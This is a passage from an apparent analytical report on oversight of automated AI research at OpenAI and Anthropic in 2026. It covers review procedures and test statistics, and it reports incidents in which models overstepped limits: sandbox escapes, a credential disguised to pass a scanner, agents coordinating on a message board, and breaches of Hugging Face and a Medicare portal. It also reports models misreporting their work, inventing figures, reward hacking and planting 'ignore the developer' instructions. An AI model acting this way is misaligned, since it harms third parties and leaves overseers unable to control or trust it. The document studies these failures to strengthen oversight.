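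OpenAI's data on human intervention are more useful for judging oversight. The company used an automated classifier to determine whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain, and these may be the ones that most needed a person's judgement.

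A falling intervention rate would also be ambiguous. An intervention shows that somebody was following the work, but a task without one may have gone well, or nobody may have been checking it.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how large it is now. A hundredfold rise from 0.01%, for example, would bring it to only 1%.

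### What the agents do

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the work, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases and measured it in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

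Agents can change work that few people would think of as automated, such as technical help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Using agents for this help saves time, but Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

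Agents also help build later agents. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Building work also includes generating data, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview, and writing the evaluations that test new models. Epoch AI's list includes operations work such as keeping large computing clusters healthy and the service to customers running. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already produce charts and look for patterns across experiments.

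High-level planning still made up a minimal part of agents' output tokens at OpenAI, which is some evidence for the company's claim that people set the direction. But token counts are a poor measure of influence, because an agent may need a million tokens to write a program and only a few hundred to recommend which model to train next.

### Fourteen measures of automated AI research

Chan and colleagues propose a set of measures that would cover such decisions. They are interested in the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets:

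oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

Automation can narrow or widen the oversight gap. Agents that write code free people to review it, and they leave far more complete logs than human colleagues do. But they also produce more work to review, and a company may employ fewer people who could review it. Even a company with enough reviewers may decide not to use them, so Chan and colleagues distinguish *oversight capacity* from the oversight a company achieves.

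| Type | Measure | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | 1. Performance on AI research tasks | Scores on tests such as replicating papers |
| Experiment | 2. People and AI compared | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams |
| Experiment | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight catches |
| Experiment | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
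| Experiment | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Reported use and productivity gains, by type of task |
| Survey | 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research, training runs and deployments |
| Operations | 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight |
| Operations | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI output with defects, by level of oversight |
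| Operations | 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research |
| Organisation | 11. Researchers | Headcount, seniority and spread of performance |
| Organisation | 12. Use of compute | Division of computing power among research activities |
| Organisation | 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending |
| Organisation | 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs |

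Some of these measures already have partial counterparts. Anthropic's Slack polls correspond to the sixth. For the twelfth, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July, or about 12% counting only the research that AI carried out.

No measure is reliable alone. Test scores, for example, leave out the unclear goals and long projects of real research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If agents take part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their output increase, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. The most informative measures can also be the hardest to get. Of the oversight measures, the retrospectives take the most effort, because a company must label its AI-generated output, record how closely people checked it, and later trace the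 defects.

The proposal leaves open what a company should do with the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues do not specify how much automation is too much, and that Anthropic reports such metrics without proposing levels that would trigger limits.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research, but deciding whether a model has crossed it takes judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

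### An inventory for a single firm

A smaller firm can review its agents with the six items below instead of fourteen measures, preferably for each agent and each team, because use can differ so much between colleagues.

| Item | What to write down | Published figures that come near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Number and share of staff who used the agent in the past week | 40% of US employees and 47% of developers, for AI tools in general |
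| Tasks a day | Number of tasks, and their share of the team's work | For volume, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and Anthropic's 30,000 agents; for share of work, the code percentages and the R&D Automation Index |
| Access | Data the agent can read, systems it can change, actions it can take without approval | None of those above |
| Length of unsupervised work | Typical and longest time between human inputs | OpenAI's task lengths and intervention rate, both indirect |
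| Share of output that a person checks | Share that someone reads or tests before it takes effect | None of those above |
| Time needed to do without the agent | Hours or days until the work could continue by other means | None of those above |

Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Across 30,000 agents, that is about 1,100 decisions per agent per day, assuming both figures cover the same agents. It is hard to convert this into a number of tasks, because each decision is a single step and a task may take five steps or five thousand.

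An entry for access might read "can read all customer records, can change draft invoices, cannot send payments". Chan and colleagues' permission lists would provide the same information for an AI developer. The usage figures cannot replace such a list, because an agent that runs for ten minutes a day may still be able to delete a database.

Published task lengths measure how long the work takes a human, not how long an agent runs unsupervised. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take humans at least 16 hours, but an agent might finish such a task much sooner, or stop every few minutes for instructions. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers state how long their models usually run without human steering, which is the figure a firm needs to estimate unsupervised time.

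Even companies that publish a lot don't report what share of AI output people check. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people. Those cases are suspected problems, so their number doesn't show how much ordinary work people read. Outsiders can study human review more easily in projects with public records. *Comprehension Audits* compares changes in human review with signs of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026.

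There is even less evidence about working without agents. METR, which runs experiments comparing developers' work with and without AI, reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). This shows that they were reluctant to do the work without AI, not that they were unable to. When OpenAI temporarily withdrew an internal model over its behaviour, one employee wrote that this came at the expense of "internal acceleration", but he gave no figure for the delay.

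A firm can learn more about how much it relies on an agent by switching the agent off for one team for a day and timing how long the work takes to resume. A one-day trial would miss losses that build up slowly, such as staff no longer knowing the code well enough to repair it themselves.

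## The review before first internal use

Reviewers can collect the usage figures and run the trial without the agent only once the agent is in use. Before first use, they must predict from tests and training records how the system will behave in jobs it has not yet done.

Anthropic first held such a review in February 2026, for Mythos Preview. Until then, it had given staff access to a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could run early snapshots in coding tools with an "auto mode", which lets an agent take many actions without a person approving each one. Mythos Preview's abilities grew so much during training that Anthropic wanted some assurance, before widespread use, that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

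### What the developer holds back

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version of the model out of Claude Code and its other internal agent tools, and only a small testing group had access. This restricted the uses most likely to cause an accident, since a model with tools can delete files as well as give bad advice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes with no live internet access. It limits what the models may do, runs them on virtual machines that isolate them from the underlying computer, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

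Once OpenAI deploys the model internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's statement. At this stage, OpenAI relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment, controls built into its systems and live monitoring. Before internal deployment, reviewers therefore mainly decide whether to relax containment, and they must use the model's behaviour inside the sandbox to predict how it will behave outside.

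OpenAI draws the line between research and internal deployment after a model's first use in the ordinary sense. Researchers already use models in the sandbox, so a team could experiment with a new model for some time before OpenAI counted it as internally deployed.

### Who tests, and what they look for

Anthropic drew its reviewers from alignment, security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. They ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel, including these:

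| Assessment | Question behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Automated behavioural audit | Does the model misbehave in situations that another model stages for it? |
| Tests with its awareness of being tested suppressed | Does it behave worse when it is less able to recognise a test? |
| Tests of evading safeguards | Could it get past monitoring if it tried? |
| Checks for sandbagging | Does it deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities? |
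| Tests of reasoning in a single pass | How much can it work out without writing anything down? |
| Replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding work | How would it have handled what staff recently asked of older models? |
| Review of recent training | What did it do when it was rewarded for results? |
| Attacks by security specialists | Can they get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys? |

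Some of these assessments concern what the model tends to do, and others what it could hide. Reviewers need both kinds, because good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model could easily conceal bad behaviour.

The replay comes closest to real work, but staff wrote those prompts for less capable models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they gave it harder tasks and more freedom, so the earlier prompts were a poor sample of how they would use it. OpenAI has used a related method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on a simulation of the company's internal use of Codex.

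### What Anthropic's team found and missed

Anthropic reports that the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it.

Less reassuringly, the early snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Its stronger single-pass reasoning also made it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. It tended to misrepresent its own work, such as by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. The team judged that the model's competence made such behavior harder to spot, though still detectable.

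Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour only after it had opened the model to staff and monitored what the model did. In a later retrospective, the company concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough on long-running agent work during the review window. Its automated auditor struggles to simulate very long sessions convincingly. The short deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures, and a small group could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company later gave the model. Anthropic also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to fix technical problems in advance.

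Anthropic calls the exercise "a coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. That seems fair, because a day of attacks by specialists would probably have exposed a model that was willing to steal its own weights on request. The company plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

### What a short test can detect

Some of what Anthropic missed was so rare that even a perfect auditor would probably not have seen it in a day. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, independently from one session to the next. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test sessions is

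1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 test sessions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If staff then run 100,000 sessions a day, the company should expect it to occur about ten times a day.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 test sessions | Test sessions needed for a 95% chance | Expected cases a day at 100,000 sessions |
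| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3 million | One every ten days |

By the same formula, if a behaviour occurred in more than about 3 sessions in 1,000, fewer than 5% of tests with 1,000 sessions would contain no instance of it. A reviewer who sees no instance in such a test can therefore rule out higher rates with the usual 95% confidence. But a rate of 3 in 1,000 would still mean 300 cases on a day with 100,000 sessions.

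The table's rows for rarer behavior are realistic. In monitoring internal use, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's completions, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A completion is a single output and a session can contain many, so the rate per session may be higher. Both figures include only the cases that the monitoring caught.

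Reviewers can also miss a case that appears in a test. If they recognise only half of these cases, the chance of catching the 1-in-10,000 behaviour falls from 9.5% to 4.9%.

A company with only one day for testing can do better than the formula suggests by deliberately causing faults instead of adding ordinary sessions. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when it ran into a bug or an outage. Suppose that 1% of sessions run into such trouble, and that the model tries to get around a restriction in 1% of those sessions and in no others. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. A thousand sessions with a deliberate fault would almost certainly expose the behaviour, while a thousand on a test computer where everything works never would.

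Reviewers can also get a larger sample from training records. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarise and rate several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of Mythos Preview's training. Opus found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. At that rate, a sample of 300,000 would contain about 150 such episodes, whereas 1,000 tests would have only a 39% chance of containing at least one. But when Anthropic first let staff use Mythos Preview, it could not tell how similar misbehaviour in training would carry over to real work.

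### When the model suspects a test

A language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, and may then behave differently from how it would when doing real work. The calculation so far does not account for this, because it treats misbehaviour like a random fault in a machine.

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that the model internally represented the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. If the model behaved perfectly in all such cases, only 710 of 1,000 test sessions would be informative, and the chance of catching the 1-in-10,000 behaviour would fall from 9.5% to 6.9%. This lowers the chance of detection much less than the behaviour's rarity does.

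The loss could be much greater if the model suspects a test mainly in the sessions that tempt it to misbehave. Those sessions, such as one with an unguarded password, may also look the most artificial. If the model recognised all of them as tests and behaved well, a clean result would give no evidence of how it treats a real password, however many sessions the testers ran.

Anthropic considers 29% low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. A model may also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Suppressing the suspicion, as the reviewers did in one assessment, is a more direct way to check whether it affects behaviour, although changing the model's internal activity could also alter other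 behaviour.

Awareness of being tested can also distort results in the other direction. A model that treats a scenario as a game may do things in it that it would never do to real files.

The problem may be growing. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He expects later Astra models to always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. That is a lot to infer from two models, but the comparison suggests that the same clean score may be weaker evidence for a newer model than for the one before it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for ways to make a model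 misbehave.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the team put its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block on agent tools. This process is quick, and the people who decide understand the evidence. But they also lead the research that a stronger model would speed up, which gives them a reason to approve it.

OpenAI's process has more layers. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI writes in its November 2026 statement that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which allows for some that the group never reviews.

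Stix and colleagues proposed a more formal division in 2025, with an *internal deployment team* for the technical and day-to-day work and an *internal deployment oversight board* above it. The people who prepare the case for using a model would then not be the only ones to judge it. Anthropic's reviewers resembled such a team, but research leadership took the place of the board.

A board would be a real check only if it could block a model's internal use and its members had no stake in the outcome. It would also have to work fast, since a 24-hour window would give members only hours to read the results of a dozen assessments. One solution would be to leave routine snapshots to the team and call in the board only for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, as Mythos Preview was.

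Outsiders could add independence. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with it as embedded assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
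- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A developer can collect evidence on training, tests and detection before staff use a model, but it can collect evidence on internal use only after they start. A four-month study is also too slow to inform a decision on whether staff may start using a model tomorrow. It is more useful for checking whether the company's own reviews can be trusted.

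The assessors' access limits what they can check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

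### What developers required in 2025

A year earlier, some developers had no formal requirements for internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, asked them whether outside testers had finished before or after broad internal deployment (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). In the July edition, one developer answered "after". Another said that before that deployment, outsiders had completed their tests for scheming, cyber-attack skills and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

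The Future of Life Institute also asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the question in another edition. One company answered "before", one answered "after", and one said that only the outside tests in those three areas had come first.

The institute also asked what safety testing the companies required before broad internal use. OpenAI replied that models at or heading for the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework, would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release them. It said it had no such model. One other company had no formal requirements, and another required the same effort for internal and external deployment.

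Safeguards during internal use also differed. One company screened internal use for misuse and gave staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and only if they had a legitimate research need. Another restricted these models in the same way, and also logged all internal inputs and outputs of its models and kept the logs for at least 30 days. All of these answers are companies' descriptions of their own policies, so they are weak evidence of what happened in practice.

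OpenAI's position has changed most clearly. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI places both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so that level is no longer hypothetical. The company now also requires a review at each change of stage, and thezvi reports that it has directed its embedded assessors to look first at models in training and internal use. But its public account of a particular model's internal use can still be very short, as in the GPT-6 Astra system card, where the section on it takes up less than a page.

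### Access after the review

After its review, Anthropic lifted the block on agent tools and made Mythos Preview available for widespread internal use. A company can learn as much with fewer accidents by widening access more gradually. With the 1-in-10,000 behaviour described earlier, a company that allows 10,000 sessions a day for three days has a 95% chance of at least one case and should expect about three. If it opens the model to everyone at 100,000 sessions a day, it should expect ten cases on the first day.

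This works only if someone notices the first harm before access widens and the company can recover from it. A company can learn from a deleted test file, but it may not recover if the first harm is the theft of its model's weights. It therefore needs restrictions against such harms that work even if the review was wrong.

### Delay and cost

The first-use review delayed internal use of Mythos Preview by one day. The usual objection to such a review is that it slows the developer down, but staff could still use the older models, so the developer lost one day of the new model's advantage.

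The expert labour a review requires may be a greater burden than the delay it causes. Anthropic spent many hundreds of hours of expert time on its full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, which went far beyond the 24-hour review. A developer could not repeat work on that scale for every snapshot, but if it reviewed only the first, staff could use later versions that further training had changed.

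Competition makes even small delays look harmful. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue argues in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was writing about protection from foreign spies, but the same pressure applies to a review that holds up research. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases.

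A company might hope to avoid the cost by keeping a risky model in-house. According to Axios' sources, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to limit future frontier models to internal use. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much longer delay, set by law. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. That is longer than the six weeks in which Mythos Preview was almost entirely internal. A law would also partly answer the objection that waiting puts a developer behind its competitors, because every developer it covers would have to wait, though developers in other countries might not.

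In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but wants the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. He argues that this would help developers improve alignment through repeated experience. Public use would produce far more sessions, in far more varied conditions, than any internal test. But under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to release Mythos Preview despite its hacking skills or build the next model without its help.

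## What went wrong with internal models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, entered other organisations' systems or published material they should have kept private. Some of these models were doing practical work for staff at the time. Others were in training or under test, so a review on the day staff gained access would have come too late to prevent the harm, and one that waited until staff used the models extensively would have come even later.

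### Accidents in limited use

The accidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, in which evaluations were stopped and material was posted publicly, happened during ordinary staff use. Staff can rerun a stopped evaluation, but nobody can be sure of fully retracting material once it has been public.

OpenAI had similar trouble with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model became known in May for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

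The clearest example came from an internal OpenAI test in which a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a method that significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for entries on GitHub. Instead of giving up at that point, as earlier models had, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and submitted a public entry.

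OpenAI disclosed the incident on 20 July. Transformer estimates that the post was made at least ten weeks earlier, in early May or before. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. A control that checked one action at a time did not stop it, but a person reading its messages could have.

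OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures and trained it to remember instructions over long sessions. It then restored limited access, monitored whole sessions, and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its July disclosure. This is good evidence for starting with a small group of users, because OpenAI found the problems while few people depended on the model. thezvi welcomes the withdrawal but warns that a developer that keeps patching one issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Such patches fix the failures people noticed but may leave others in place.

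### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used.

The trouble began in training two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent tried to reach the internet through a server that supplied agents with software packages. It failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. The server gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and by 26 May some of them had reached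 the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before it connected its own agents to the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | One team noticed, but no wider response followed |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
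| 5 July | An outage of the package server and signs of an administrator-level break-in | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a security incident | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

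OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, which responders had traced eight days earlier. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because the people who had the information did not stop the test or tell others why the information mattered.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several of the company's systems. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers or products.

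METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

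OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never joined the board. But communication made rare discoveries much more dangerous. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Among 20,000 agents that work separately, about two will get out. If those two can post instructions, hundreds of others can follow. Reviewers usually calculate how many test sessions they need by assuming that sessions are independent, but these sessions were not.

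The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Faulty tasks probably contributed a great deal. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, but METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks.

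The test conditions made matters worse because OpenAI, to measure the models' full abilities, ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. In a later evaluation, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also played a part in the attack, though a smaller one, while OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards. A safety review of the customer version would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model would behave in these tests.

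Some agents that found the board refused to join because they considered the hacking unethical. Others voiced the same doubts but went ahead anyway, including one that did so after another agent posted "GO". A reviewer who sampled only the refusals would have had a much better impression of the model.

METR's investigation has limits. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the report. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response, so the record of missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

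Agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access, then took control of a research cluster. This attack, not the one on Hugging Face, set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI shut down the research model and related ones, and restricted access to their weights. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, on its latest models intended for release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart of its largest planned training run to 28 August. The company also moved risky work to more isolated sandboxes, extended its monitoring and set clearer rules on who can stop a run.

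### The Medicare portal

While searching for similar behaviour, OpenAI found a break-in that it had missed in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that an Australian minister released on 23 November.

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent had internet access but lacked the safeguards typical of public models. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

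OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", so no employee needed the answer for practical work. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in reporting the case was more serious than the damage. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, but waited another four weeks before emailing a public address for security tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email about 36 hours later.

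At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, promised to notify affected parties immediately and do more monitoring during training. He also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That review may uncover more cases from before the Hugging Face breach.

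### Anthropic's models under test

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest of the tests to April.

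The tests ran in an outside organisation's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards and had been told they had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

Anthropic suspects that the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models did not have to break out of a sandbox, so these cases are evidence about their caution, not their ability to escape. It is unlikely that every such failure happened because a model wrongly believed it was offline. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model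 still took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before resuming external tests, it asked testers to check that the sandbox was sealed, confirm that the tasks could be solved, state in the prompt what the model may access, and monitor runs live. A search of recent internal evaluations found no escapes from Anthropic's own sandbox system, but it did find faulty settings that models had used. None of these had led to an external breach.

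Anthropic traces some of this behaviour to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task as intended. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

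To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports reviewing the training tasks as well as the finished model. But the experiment concentrated flaws that are normally spread among many sound tasks, and another language model simulated the results of the tested model's actions.

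### Smaller cases and the September pause

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases along with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its new procedure for disclosing such behaviour. Most involved agents that went around an obstacle instead of reporting it:

- On 15 May, an internal model looking for revenue figures used access keys that strangers had left exposed online. When it still could not get the figures, it invented them and attributed them to the source the user had requested. OpenAI discovered this ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report.
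- In April, agents that were supposed to share a workbook through local files could not open one another's copies, so one agent uploaded it to a public website. Mediafax reports that OpenAI repaired the faulty file system and later switched off live internet access during training.
- On 18 July, an unreleased model related to Astra added unrelated instructions to the summaries it wrote to continue its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, the first of them on 9 August.

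Four days after OpenAI published these cases, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

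OpenAI also held back a version of Astra from release after it failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The pre-release review worked, but it could not undo anything that had happened in training.

### The cases by stage and depth of use

| Case | Date in 2026 | Stage | Practical use of the model at the time |
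| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board and reach the internet | May | Training | None reported |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Training or test | None reported |
| An OpenAI agent queries an outside chatbot | 20 September | Training | None reported |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model posts to GitHub | Early May or before | Test | Limited |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Test | A few staff, for research |
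| OpenAI's agents take over a research cluster | 19 July | Test | None reported |
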